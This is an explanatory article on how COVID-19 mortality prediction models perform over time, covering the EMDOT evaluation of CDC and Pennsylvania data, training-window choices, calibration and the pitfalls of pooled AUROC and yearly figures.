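The first bracket compares training sets of equal size and shows the effect of using recent patients. The second compares training sets from the same months and shows the effect of having fewer patients.

The first possible deployment date is June 2020, the fourth month, because a four-month window needs four months of data. With T = 27 months in the CDC data and a window of W = 4,

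models = T − W + 1 = 24

results = 24 + 23 + … + 1 = 24 × 25 / 2 = 300

Of these 300 combinations of a model and a test month, 24 are in-period and 276 are out-of-period. The 24 months of Pennsylvania data give 21 models and 231 results.

These counts are for one model type and one training rule. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the procedure for five random splits, and for logistic regression they tried eight strengths of regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small. An all-period evaluation of logistic regression therefore takes 5 × 8 = 40 fits, and EMDOT takes 24 × 40 = 960. The researchers acknowledge the extra computing time and suggest using a sample of the patients when faster but noisier estimates are enough.

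### Two COVID-19 datasets

Zhou and colleagues applied EMDOT to six sources of medical data, two of which concern COVID-19. The table compares these two, and its last row gives the average training set size for a four-month window.

| | CDC | Southwestern Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Case surveillance reports | EHRs of one care provider |
| Period | March 2020–May 2022 | March 2020–February 2022 |
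| Patients | 941,140, all hospitalized | 35,293, in or out of hospital |
| Deaths | 190,786 (20.3%) | 1,516 within 90 days (4.3%) |
| Aged 70 and over | 39% | 19% |
| Main inputs | Age group, sex, race, state, county, symptoms, intensive care, ventilation | Age, blood tests, diagnoses, drugs, vaccinations, place of test |
| Training data in a window | About 112,000 patients, 22,600 deaths | About 2,900 patients, 126 deaths |

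The CDC file consists of individual case reports from health departments, so it has no blood tests and few clinical details. The version of 6 June 2022 had 74.8 million entries. Zhou and colleagues selected the 24.7 million laboratory-confirmed cases, then kept only those marked as hospitalized. This second step removed 96% of the confirmed cases, including everyone whose hospitalization field was blank.

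They counted a patient as dead if the death field was marked "yes" and as a survivor otherwise. The two groups add up to the whole cohort, so the survivors must include patients with an unknown outcome. The file came out only one to five weeks after the positive tests from May 2022, so it probably lacks some deaths among patients from its final month or two. This makes any change in accuracy in those months hard to interpret.

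The provider in the Pennsylvania data tested 193,583 people for COVID-19, and 45,882 tested positive. Of those, Zhou and colleagues excluded 10,506 who had been on a ventilator or in intensive care in the previous 30 days, and another 83 whose test came too late. They defined the inputs relative to the first positive test. In the CDC file, the fields for intensive care and ventilation can describe events days after admission. A CDC model that uses these fields could not make the same predictions when the patient arrives, so its AUROC probably overstates its value for triage.

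### The all-period figures

The table gives the AUROC of each model type with all-period training. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over random splits.

| Model type | CDC | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.837 (±0.001) | 0.928 (±0.005) |
| Boosted trees | 0.851 (±0.001) | 0.930 (±0.004) |
| Neural network | 0.852 (±0.002) | 0.928 (±0.006) |

The two more flexible model types have a small but clear advantage over logistic regression on the CDC data, but all three types perform almost equally well on the Pennsylvania data. The higher figures for Pennsylvania don't show that its models are better, because that cohort includes many young outpatients, who are easy to rank.

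An earlier version of the study, *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2022), reported 0.914 for logistic regression and 0.926 for boosted trees on the Pennsylvania data. Both versions had the same numbers of patients and deaths, so a change in the analysis moved the logistic regression result by 0.014, more than the gap between any two model types in either version. Differences this small are a poor reason for a hospital to choose one model type over another.

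### Why deployable models did worse

Zhou and colleagues also measured the all-period logistic regression's AUROC for each month and compared it with the AUROCs of the models from the simulated deployments. In most months, the all-period model ranked patients better than any model a hospital could have had by then. They show this gap in charts but do not report its average.

The all-period model trains on more patients than an all-historical model, and its training data include the test month and later months. On the Pennsylvania data, it trains on about 17,600 people, while an all-historical model from August 2020 has only the training parts of the first six months. The performance gap between the two models therefore reflects both the pandemic's changes and the smaller sample.

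The second advantage shrinks as the deployment date moves later. An all-historical model deployed in the last month uses the training data from every month, so it is almost the same as the all-period model. The two must then have nearly equal in-period results, whatever happened during the pandemic.

Monthly results also show rises and falls that a single all-period figure cannot. On the CDC data, models trained after December 2020 had a slightly higher AUROC than earlier ones. The rise coincided with the winter surge, which greatly increased the number of patients. The additional training data probably explains little of the rise, because the subsampled control, which trained logistic regression on far fewer patients, did about as well as the full history. Changes in who was admitted, or in how completely health departments filled in the reports, could also have raised the AUROC.

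By January 2022, at the peak of the omicron wave, the in-period AUROC on the CDC data had fallen. Staleness cannot explain this, since an in-period test uses a model trained on patients from the same month. The older models' results also loosely rose and fell with the in-period results, which suggests that patients were harder to rank in some months, whatever the model. Vaccination is one possible reason for the fall in January 2022. The CDC inputs leave it out, so even a newly trained model could not rank vaccinated patients as lower risk than otherwise similar unvaccinated ones. Incidental cases could also lower the AUROC, because these patients may die of conditions that the file barely describes. A case-mix-corrected AUROC for each month would help show whether the patients were harder to rank or the model was worse, but Zhou and colleagues did not calculate one.

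The Pennsylvania results varied more in the early months, when there were few patients. From December 2020, as patient numbers rose, the performance of newly trained models seemed to decline less over time. Some of this apparent improvement may be due to better measurement, since the early months had few deaths.

### Recent months or the full history

The two datasets gave opposite answers about which training rule is better. All the results in this table are for logistic regression.

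| Comparison | What differs | CDC | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampled against all-historical | Number of patients | About equal | Subsampled worse |
| Sliding window against subsampled | How recent the patients are | Sliding window better | About equal |
| Sliding window against all-historical | Both | Sliding window better | All-historical better |

On the CDC data, the sliding window performed best at every staleness. Training on fewer patients barely hurt performance, because even an average window contains about 22,600 deaths, and training on recent patients improved it. On the Pennsylvania data, the sliding window was too small, and the extra patients from a longer history helped more than any benefit of using recent ones.

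The sliding window's advantage in AUROC on the CDC data was small, around 0.02 at most, judging by the chart of differences, which runs from about −0.02 to 0.02. The scale for the Pennsylvania data is five times as wide, and those results are much noisier.

The CDC result may also mean that data from spring 2020 made the predictions worse. From September 2020 on, which covers 21 of the 24 models, a four-month window excludes all patients from March to May 2020, while the all-historical training set always includes them. Those three months differed from later ones in testing, crowding and treatment. The sliding window may have performed better mainly because it dropped them. If so, a hospital could do as well by deleting the first wave and keeping everything after it. Zhou and colleagues tried only one window length and did not test a history without the first wave, so their results cannot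 show which explanation is right.

Old data can also protect a model when record-keeping changes. One of the other datasets contains lung cancer patients from US registries, which used a particular set of codes for the extent of disease from 1988 to 2003. When the codes disappeared, AUROC dropped sharply for models trained only on the years that used them. Models trained on samples of the full history avoided the drop, probably because their data included earlier patients without these codes. COVID-19 records changed in similar ways, such as when a new diagnosis code was added for pneumonia due to COVID-19. Zhou and colleagues suggest more generally that training on a mixture of past conditions may prepare a model for when similar conditions return.

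In all their data sources except the CDC data, training on the full history was more reliable as models became stale. They recommend considering a sliding window of recent data when conditions change quickly, the model is simple, the inputs are few and the data are plentiful. Most single hospitals resemble the Pennsylvania provider more than the CDC file, so for ranking patients the evidence favors keeping the full history. For these models, a window becomes large enough somewhere between 126 and 22,600 deaths. Two datasets cannot narrow this range, especially since they also differ in their inputs.

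### Which type of model ages best

On the CDC data, boosted trees and neural networks ranked patients better than logistic regression when the models were less than seven months stale, but fell behind it as staleness increased further. On the Pennsylvania data, the three model types performed about equally throughout. All these models used all-historical training, so it is unknown whether the order would also reverse with a sliding window.

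A plausible explanation is that flexible models pick up detailed but temporary patterns, such as combinations of age, state and symptoms. Logistic regression gives each input one weight, which limits how closely it can fit a particular period. If this explanation is right, a hospital that updates its model once a year or less would choose the wrong type of model by relying on the all-period table.

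However, the seven-month figure comes from averages over different sets of models, as the next table shows for the CDC data.

| Staleness in months | Models in the average | Last training month | Test months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | June 2020–May 2022 | June 2020–May 2022 |
| 7 | 17 | June 2020–October 2021 | January 2021–May 2022 |
| 14 | 10 | June 2020–March 2021 | August 2021–May 2022 |
| 21 | 3 | June–August 2020 | March–May 2022 |

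The average for fresh models includes every deployment date, while the average for very stale ones includes only models trained in 2020. This alone can reverse the order. Suppose that boosted trees have an AUROC 0.01 lower than logistic regression in every model deployed in 2020, and 0.01 higher in every later model, and that neither gap changes as the models age. Seven of the 24 models date from 2020. The average advantage of the trees is then

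staleness 0: (17 − 7) × 0.01 / 24 = +0.004

staleness 10: (7 − 7) × 0.01 / 14 = 0

staleness 14: (3 − 7) × 0.01 / 10 = −0.004

In the example, the trees appear to lose their lead after ten months, although neither model has become worse relative to the other. Following each deployment date separately would avoid this problem, and Zhou and colleagues plot these separate curves for all three model types. But their seven-month threshold comes from the averages, so it should not be treated as a general expiry date for flexible models.

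The boosted trees seem to recover at a staleness of about 21 months, but the researchers note that only three models are old enough to be tested at that point. They therefore gray out the part of the chart where the first four-month window makes up at least half of the all-historical data. If they counted in months, the gray area for the CDC data starts at a staleness of 19 months.

In the study's other datasets, boosted trees stayed ahead over the whole period for breast cancer and for patients waiting for a liver transplant, but logistic regression was best from the start for intensive-care patients.

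### The models trained around June 2021

To look for causes, Zhou and colleagues drew "diagnostic plots" that show each model's largest later drop in AUROC next to the weights of the most important inputs and the share of patients with each feature. When a drop in AUROC coincided with a sudden change in the data, they treated that change as a possible explanation.

On the CDC data, the largest drops occurred in models trained around June 2021, when the patients' ages and home states shifted. This shift is a reasonable explanation for the drops, since the delta wave began soon afterwards and hit some states much earlier than others. But many other things changed that summer, and the plots cannot separate their effects from those of age and state.

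The size of the drop may also be partly an artifact of the measure, which compares a model's starting AUROC with that of its worst later month. June 2021 was a quiet month between two waves, and the starting AUROC comes from only a tenth of its patients, so it is less precise than in a surge month. If those patients were also easy to rank, the starting AUROC would be high and the later drop would look large even if the model had not become worse. Models deployed later had fewer months left in which a bad result could occur, which makes their largest drop smaller on average.

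A change in patients' ages alone would be covariate shift, which can lower the AUROC without making the predictions wrong. A change in the mix of states, however, could make them wrong if the model's weights for the states are unreliable. According to their caption, the supporting charts show how deaths were distributed across age groups and states. This adds to the uncertainty, since a group's share of deaths can rise when more of its members reach hospital or when those who do are more likely to die.

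An analyst could test the cause of the drop more directly by repeating the evaluation within one state, where the mix of states cannot change, or by weighting later patients so that their ages and states match those of June 2021. If the drop disappeared, the change in patients would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the relation between features and death would probably have changed.

### What the CDC models relied on

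The weights of the all-period logistic regression suggest that the state inputs are a weakness. Raising e to a feature's weight gives the factor by which that feature multiplies the odds of death.

| Input | Weight | Factor for the odds of death |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Delaware | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| Aged 80 and over | 1.97 | 7.1 |
| Lives in Georgia | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| Aged 70–79 | 1.38 | 4.0 |
| Lives in a county named Wichita | 1.29 | 3.6 |
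| On a ventilator | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| Lives in a county named Sumner | −1.14 | 0.3 |

According to this model, living in Delaware raises the odds of death more than being over 80 and far more than being on a ventilator. The weight for a patient's county could offset part of the Delaware effect, but no weight outside the ten largest exceeds 1.12 in absolute value. A Delaware patient's odds would therefore still be about three times those of a patient whose state and county both have a weight of zero.

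The much higher apparent risk for hospital patients in Delaware probably reflects how states reported cases rather than a real difference in risk. If a state recorded hospitalization mainly for people who later died, its hospitalized cases would appear to have a very high death rate. The makeup of the cohort also suggests uneven reporting. New York has about 6% of the US population but 20% of the patients, and Washington has more patients than Florida, which has nearly three times as many people. The county inputs also seem to be names without states, so one weight may cover two unrelated places, such as the Wichita Counties in Kansas and Texas or the Sumner Counties in Kansas and Tennessee.

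When a state changes its reporting, its state weight becomes wrong even if nothing changes in its hospitals. Part of the decline in the CDC models' performance may therefore come from changes in reporting. The results are also of little use for judging a model used in a single hospital, where nearly all patients live in the same state and the state weight cannot help rank them by risk.

The CDC data contain little information on severity. Ventilation status is unknown or missing for 81% of patients, and the models treat "missing" as a separate category. For most patients, the models therefore rely on age, place, symptoms and a few other fields. If health departments filled in the ventilation field more often, the predicted risks would change, as in the ferritin example.

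The Pennsylvania models have a milder form of this weakness. Four of their ten largest weights are for missing values, three for drugs and one for body mass index, and all four lower the predicted risk. People with little information on record were probably healthier or had less contact with the provider.

### Whether the models used the month

The list of inputs for the CDC data includes the calendar month and a "relative month", which presumably counts months from the start of the data. The list also includes hospitalization, which is "yes" for every patient in the cohort, so it may just name the available columns. The instructions for the published code, acmi-lab's *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time (EMDOT)*, use a toy breast cancer dataset and do not show whether the CDC models used the two month columns.

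If they did, the effect would depend on the model type. In a logistic regression, the month would add the same amount to the log odds of every patient in a test month, so their ranking and the monthly AUROC would not change, as with infection levels in the English models.

Boosted trees and neural networks can combine the month with other inputs, so including the month can change how they rank patients within a month. A tree that splits the data at May 2021 would treat every later month like the last part of its training data. A neural network would receive relative-month values outside its training range, with unpredictable results. This could be one reason the flexible models' performance declined more over time on the CDC data. An analyst could check this by removing the month columns and repeating the evaluation.

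Including the month as a predictor could also distort the risks predicted by logistic regression. Suppose the log odds of death fell by 0.1 a month during training. A model that extended this trend would multiply everyone's odds by e^−1.2, or 0.30, after another year. If mortality had stopped falling after training, the model would predict far too few deaths, but its AUROC would stay the same.

### Calibration

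Zhou and colleagues did not measure calibration. They report the AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve, neither of which tests whether a predicted risk of 20% is correct. The precision–recall curve plots the positive predictive value (PPV) against the share of deaths that a model flags, over all possible cut-offs. The area under it also depends on how the model ranks patients, but its baseline is the share of patients who die, about 0.20 in the CDC data and 0.04 in the Pennsylvania data. It can therefore fall simply because fewer patients die.

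Training on recent data instead of the full history can change the predicted number of deaths without changing how a model ranks patients. Suppose a hospital treats the same number and kind of patients every month, and mortality is 20% in the first four months and 10% in the next four. An all-historical model deployed in the eighth month predicts an average risk of 15%, while a sliding-window model predicts 10%. If mortality stays at 10% in the ninth month, O:E is 0.67 for the first model and 1.00 for the second. Their AUROCs can still be identical if the fall in risk did not change the order of the patients. The Pennsylvania result therefore favors the full history for ranking, but the full history could be worse for predicting the number of deaths.

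Adding calibration to EMDOT would take little computing time, because EMDOT already produces a predicted risk for every patient in every test month. For each of the 300 results, the analyst would only have to divide the observed deaths by the sum of these risks to get the O:E. In an average Pennsylvania month, though, chance alone would usually put the O:E between about 0.75 and 1.25.

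## What yearly and single-period figures hide

Zhou and colleagues report results for each month, but most studies give one figure for a year or the whole study period. Such a figure can mislead in several ways, and US insurance claims from 2020 to 2023 show how large the effects can be. *PandemicPrediction*, by Fridgeirsson and Reps, used these claims to check the Seek-COVER models, a set of risk scores built on influenza patients at the start of the pandemic.

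### Errors that cancel within a year

The claims cover members of large US commercial and Medicare Advantage health plans. The table gives the number of people with a COVID-19 diagnosis or positive test in each quarter of 2022, and the number who died. The last two columns show results for a hypothetical model that assigns everyone the year's average risk, 0.74%.

| Quarter of 2022 | Cases | Deaths | Death rate | Expected deaths | O:E |
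|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 636,005 | 7,498 | 1.18% | 4,685 | 1.60 |
| April–June | 362,324 | 1,233 | 0.34% | 2,669 | 0.46 |
| July–September | 491,615 | 2,359 | 0.48% | 3,621 | 0.65 |
| October–December | 330,082 | 2,317 | 0.70% | 2,432 | 0.95 |
| Whole year | 1,820,026 | 13,407 | 0.74% | 13,407 | 1.00 |

The model predicts 2,813 too few deaths in the first quarter and 2,813 too many in the other three combined, so the O:E for the year is 1.00. A calibration plot for the whole year would not show these errors either, because it groups patients by predicted risk, regardless of date.

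A real model could adjust for covariate shift between quarters, for example if the winter patients were older, but not for concept shift, such as the fall in mortality when the omicron subvariant BA.2 replaced BA.1. Quarterly figures can hide errors in the same way. The omicron wave peaked in January 2022 and March was much quieter, so the O:E of 1.60 is an average of months that probably differed.

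### Surges dominate the average

The first quarter of 2022 had 35% of the year's cases and 56% of its deaths, so a figure for the year mainly describes that quarter. The imbalance is greater in the Cedars-Sinai data, where 385 of 412 deaths fell within a surge that lasted 107 of the 257 days. Suppose a model had an AUROC of 0.90 for the patients who died in the surge and ranked the other 27 deaths no better than chance. Its AUROC for the whole period would be

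(385 × 0.90 + 27 × 0.50) / 412 = 0.87

A hospital would probably accept that figure, although the model would have been useless on most days.

Whether this weighting is a fault depends on how the figure is used. If a hospital wants to know how well a model served its past patients, surges should count for more, because more patients came then and triage matters most during surges. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model next month, in a quiet period, learns little from a figure based almost entirely on surge patients.

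### Most pairs come from different months

The AUROC has a further problem, because it compares pairs of patients. When an analyst pools several months, every patient who died is paired with every survivor from every month. Let Dₘ be the number of deaths in month m, Sₘ′ the number of survivors in month m′, and D and S the totals. The pooled AUROC is then a weighted average:

AUROC = Σₘ Σₘ′ wₘₘ′ Aₘₘ′

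wₘₘ′ = (Dₘ × Sₘ′) / (D × S)

Here Aₘₘ′ is the chance that a patient who died in month m had a higher predicted risk than a survivor from month m′, with ties counting as half. The terms with m = m′ are the ordinary monthly AUROCs. The CDC data cover 27 months. If every month had the same number of patients and the same mortality, there would be 27 × 27 = 729 terms, and only 27 of them, about 4% of the weight, would compare patients from the same month.

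A model can score better on pairs of patients from different months by assigning higher risk to patients from the deadlier months. For example, a hypothetical hospital admits 1,000 patients in a bad month and 1,000 in a good month, and half of each group are old. In the bad month, 35% of old patients and 5% of young patients die. In the good month, 9% of old patients and 1% of young patients die. The table compares three models.

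| What the model uses | AUROC, bad month | AUROC, good month | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Age only | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Age and month | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The first model uses no patient information, yet its pooled AUROC is well above 0.5. Adding the month to the age model raises the pooled AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80 but doesn't improve the ranking within either month, so it would not help a doctor choose between patients who are in the hospital at the same time.

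The effect is also substantial in the claims data. Across the 13 quarters that Fridgeirsson and Reps list, only about 9% of the possible pairs consist of two people from the same quarter. Quarterly death rates ranged from 4.9% in spring 2020 to 0.34% in spring 2022, and a rule that gave everyone the death rate of their quarter would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.66.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an artificial example in which a map coordinate has an AUROC of 0.73 over a whole region, but 0.47 and 0.50 in the region's two halves. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) uses the same split into pairs within and between groups to judge predictors of whether a language model will solve a problem. Any score that is constant within a group has a within-group AUROC of 0.5, however high its pooled AUROC.

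Even without a date column, an all-period mortality model can learn which patients came from deadlier months, because some inputs reveal the period indirectly, such as a prescription for remdesivir or the newer diagnosis code for pneumonia due to COVID-19. This can raise the model's pooled AUROC. An analyst can check for this effect by calculating the pooled AUROC of the month alone and comparing it with the model's. The all-period figures for the CDC data, 0.84 to 0.85, may include some of this increase, since the listed inputs include the month. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured the gap between all-period and deployable models, because they compared the models month by month.

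Pooling months can also make a model look worse. A model that doesn't use the date may give a young patient who died in a month with high mortality a lower risk than an old patient who survived in a month with low mortality, which lowers the pooled AUROC.

van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, examined the same problem for hospitals instead of months. They argue that if doctors use a model to make decisions within a hospital, its AUROC should compare patients within that hospital. Their example is a model of death after brain injury, tested on 2,081 patients in 35 European hospitals. The overall figure was 0.80, but half of the hospitals had values outside the range 0.70 to 0.81.

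The average of such values depends on how they are weighted. Giving each hospital equal weight produced 0.75, while weighting by statistical precision produced 0.84, partly because one small hospital with a high value had a misleadingly small standard error. The researchers recommend a random-effects average, which was 0.77. It assumes that hospitals truly differ and therefore gives them more similar weights. They also calculated an expected range of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new hospital, which is more useful to a new user than the average. The same method can be applied to months instead of hospitals to give an average monthly AUROC and a range for a future month, provided that the future month resembles the past ones.

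### Three years of the Seek-COVER models

In *Seek COVER*, Williams, Markus and colleagues (2022) developed the Seek-COVER models on influenza data, aiming to have a risk score ready before there was enough COVID-19 data to build one. Their development data came from the same claims database and covered 2,082,277 adults who saw a doctor for influenza or flu-like symptoms before 2020. Of these, 11,407 (0.55%) died within 30 days.

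They built models for three outcomes: hospital admission with pneumonia, pneumonia that led to intensive treatment or death, and death from any cause within 30 days. For each outcome, a logistic regression first selected from 31,917 candidate predictors, mainly earlier diagnoses and drugs. The death model kept 205 of them. Clinicians then reduced the list to seven conditions: cancer, chronic lung disease, diabetes, heart disease, high blood pressure, high blood fats and kidney disease. With age and sex, these make up the short scores. The points convert to a risk by

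risk = 1 / (1 + e^((93 − points) / 10))

A woman of 63 with diabetes and heart disease has 47 points on the death score, COVER-F, which gives a risk of 1%.

On influenza patients, COVER-F had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the 205-predictor model and 0.91 for age and sex alone, so adding the seven conditions did not improve how well it ranked patients by risk. On COVID-19 patients from the first months of 2020, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 among US veterans to 0.90 in South Korea. It often underestimated risk at a New York medical center whose data mostly covered hospitalized patients, 12% of whom died. Williams and colleagues suggested recalibrating the scores locally before use.

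No updates to the models had been planned, so Fridgeirsson and Reps tested how the unchanged models performed over time. They divided 4.2 million COVID-19 cases between 1 January 2020 and 1 June 2023 into fourteen three-month periods and calculated the AUROC and average calibration error for each. Their table of cases and deaths omits the last period, in spring 2023.

The AUROC was highest in the winter of 2020–21 and had fallen by about 0.07 by early 2023, as vaccines, treatments and omicron arrived. A single figure for the three years would have hidden this decline. Chance cannot explain it, because every listed quarter except the first had more than 1,200 deaths, which puts the standard error below 0.01. Changes in patient mix may explain part of it, since the study reports no AUROC corrected for case mix.

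Whether the short or long version of the models performed better depended on the outcome and the period. For death, the short version ranked patients better in 8 of the 14 periods, and the two performed alike from 2022. For hospitalization, the short version was better throughout. For respiratory failure, the two were equal until late 2021, when the long version became better.

The study's calibration measure, Eavg, is an average absolute error like the ICI. For death, it was below 0.025 in every period, with a median of 0.003. For hospitalization and respiratory failure, it was about 0.25 in the first quarter of 2020, when few people could get a test and 28% of recorded cases went to hospital. The median was 0.025 for hospitalization and 0.032 for respiratory failure.

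Fridgeirsson and Reps conclude that a few predictors of general frailty carry over from one respiratory disease to another, and that monitoring models built on them and occasionally recalibrating may be enough, without retraining. The hospitalization results partly support this, since a model with 521 predictors ranked patients worse than one with nine. But recalibrating with an intercept and slope does not change the order of patients, so it cannot restore the lost 0.07. The study did not fit any model to COVID-19 patients, so it is unknown whether retraining could restore it. The researchers leave that comparison to future work. The respiratory failure results suggest that richer inputs could have helped after 2021. The test also favored the models, because the patients came from the database Williams and colleagues had used to build them.

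### A small error next to a 0.3% death rate

An average error of 0.003 means predictions are off by an average of 0.3 percentage points. In spring 2020, when 4.9% of recorded cases died, a model that overestimated everyone's risk by 0.3 points would have had an O:E of 0.94. In spring 2022, when 0.34% died, the same error would have given an O:E of 0.53, meaning the model predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred.

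When deaths are rare, a model can have a small average error and still predict far too many or too few deaths. The hypothetical model in the 2022 table has average errors of 0.0044, 0.0040, 0.0026 and 0.0003 in the four quarters, all far below 0.025, but its O:E ranges from 0.46 to 1.60. A model that predicted no deaths would have an error equal to the death rate, so it would stay below 0.025 in 12 of the 13 listed quarters. The reported figures therefore do not show that COVER-F predicted the right number of deaths in any quarter after the first wave.

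An error of 0.3 percentage points hardly affects the decision about whether one person can stay at home. Across the 362,324 cases of spring 2022, though, it amounts to 1,087 deaths, compared with the 1,233 that occurred. Reports on a rare outcome should give O:E next to the average error.

### When monthly results are noise

Shorter periods can make chance variation look like a change in performance. If a model's performance never changes and an analyst tests it in 24 separate months, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The lowest of 20 monthly AUROCs that differ only by chance will on average be about 1.9 standard errors below the true value. The standard error for an average month of the Pennsylvania records is 0.022, so the lowest AUROC would suggest a drop of about 0.04.

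The random-effects method helps to separate real change from chance. Roughly,

real variance = observed variance of the monthly AUROCs − average squared standard error

Suppose the monthly AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each has a standard error of 0.044. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance leaves 0.0025 − 0.0019 = 0.0006, or a real standard deviation of about 0.024. About three quarters of the observed variance would then be due to chance. This calculation estimates how much the months differ overall, but it cannot identify which months were truly worse.

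Another approach reduces the noise in each month's value. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* starts from the case-mix-corrected AUROC, which needs no outcomes and so is less affected by having few deaths. The analyst recalibrates the predictions to the new patients, then calculates the AUROC expected from the recalibrated risks. The result reflects both the patient mix and how well the model's weights still fit those patients. It relies on the recalibrated risks being right, so it could miss a change that affects only some patients, such as the frail.

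### Months, quarters, waves or a fixed number of patients

A unit of time should be long enough to include enough deaths for a reliable test of a model, but short enough that little changes within it. Williams and colleagues cite a minimum of 100 patients with the outcome. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, required 150 in the smaller outcome group for one set of prediction tasks and accepted 40 for another with smaller cohorts. The table applies several units of time to the Pennsylvania records, which include 1,516 deaths over 24 months. It simplifies the period into five waves of equal size.

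| Unit | Average deaths | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 63 | 0.022 |
| 2,000 patients | 86 | 0.019 |
| Quarter | 190 | 0.013 |
| Wave | 303 | 0.010 |
| Year | 758 | 0.006 |

An average month falls short of the threshold of 100 deaths, but an average quarter meets it. Quiet periods have fewer deaths than these averages, and months and quarters each have their own drawbacks.

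Calendar quarters don't line up with the waves of the epidemic. The winter surge of 2020–21 peaked in January, so the Seek-COVER periods split it in two, and the delta wave peaked just before the boundary between two quarters. But quarters are easy to compare across hospitals, and nobody can choose their boundaries after seeing the results.

Grouping patients by wave puts together those who faced similar conditions, but wave dates differ by region and are clear only afterwards, so a hospital cannot use them to monitor a model in use. Wave groups can also be too broad. Northwell's alpha group combined the first surge with spring 2021, although survival was quite different in the two periods.

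Windows with a fixed number of patients keep the precision steadier, but they vary in length. Cedars-Sinai received about 60 patients a day during the surge and about 7 a day before it. At those rates, a window of 2,000 patients would take about a month to fill during the surge and more than nine months before it, long enough for a variant or vaccine to arrive partway through. Fixing the number of deaths instead keeps the precision even steadier, but makes the windows even longer in quiet periods.

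Yearly figures suit conditions that change slowly. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) looked for year-by-year changes in a wide range of outcomes from 2015 to 2020, with about 0.8 million patients in its smaller cohorts. For COVID-19, yearly figures would have combined the first surge with the summer and the start of the winter wave. Some data can't be split into shorter periods. Zhou and colleagues had only a three-year range for each patient in two of their other datasets, and they suspect that this smoothed the results.

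A reasonable compromise for a single hospital is to start with monthly periods and merge neighboring months that have few deaths until each period has about 100. Merging should stop at known breaks, such as a new admission-testing rule or a new dominant variant, even if that leaves a period too small for a firm result. National datasets are large enough to use months, or even weeks, without merging.

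### How rarely studies split by time

Few studies face these choices, because most ignore dates. Besides the 23 conference papers from 2022, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 20 from the same conference in 2021, one of which split its data by time. They also looked at the first 20 machine learning papers that a search of the journal *Radiology* returned for 2022 and 2023. Fourteen of these trained or tested a model. Thirteen of the 14 ignored time, and the other did not specify its split. One reason studies ignore dates is that the owners of public medical datasets often remove them to protect patients' privacy.

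More recent reviews cover other conditions and use different criteria, so their counts do not show a trend. A 2025 review of gestational diabetes, *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, found 103 models, 9 of which had been tested on patients from a later period at the same center. In 2026, *Before Sepsis Strikes* reported that 15 of 45 studies of sepsis after surgery had tested their main model on a later period, at another hospital or through independent researchers. Only 9 of the 45 reported an explicit calibration analysis. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies that used data from one Chinese children's hospital. The three that predicted death among general, respiratory or pneumonia patients all used random splits, and none reported calibration. The database shifts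 each patient's dates separately, so a split by real date would have been difficult.

The way data are split into training and test sets can change the result considerably. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) trained the same six types of model twice to predict a switch from intravenous to oral treatment, once with a random split of patients and once with the last 20% of patients as the test set. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.847 with the random split and 0.780 with the split by time. Four other types lost between 0.04 and 0.10, and the sixth was close to chance in both tests. Performance does not always drop on later patients, though. One sepsis model, for liver transplant patients, scored 0.731 in internal testing and 0.755 on a later period, while another fell from 0.819 to 0.73 (interval 0.54 to 0.92).

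Splitting by date also doesn't prevent the same person from appearing in both the training and test sets. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) reports this kind of overlap in records of hard drives, loans, students and intensive-care stays. When each dataset was split after its earliest 80% of records, 52% to 95% of the units had records on both sides. COVID-19 cohorts that keep only the first positive test, such as the Pennsylvania one, avoid the problem. Cohorts that count reinfections need a split by patient as well as by date.

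## Ranking and predicted risk across waves in hospital studies

Most people in the Seek-COVER claims data never went to hospital. Hospital researchers usually ran a simpler test, fitting a model to first-wave patients and applying it unchanged to patients from later waves. Ranking held while calibration failed in New York, Barcelona and Massachusetts in late 2020, and the results are often summarised this way. Elsewhere, calibration held or the model predicted too few deaths, and in one Dutch cohort ranking collapsed in the omicron wave.

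### The cohorts

One team fitted the Northwell COVID-19 Survival model (NOCOS) to 12,163 patients from New York and the COVID Outcome Prediction in the Emergency Department model (COPE) to 5,831 patients from the Netherlands, all admitted between March and August 2020. It then tested each model in both places on patients admitted between September and December. Both models use age, sex, vital signs and blood tests from the emergency department to predict death or transfer to a hospice within 28 days.

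Two other models cover only people aged 70 and over. In *The influence of the dynamic context of the pandemic*, van Raaij, Zahra and colleagues built a model from demographics, frailty and severity on arrival, using first-wave data from COVID-OLD, a Dutch study of 3,067 inpatients. In *COVID-19 machine learning model predicts outcomes in older patients*, Mamandipoor, Bruno and colleagues trained boosted trees on 2,143 European intensive care patients admitted before 1 December 2020 and tested them on 715 admitted later.

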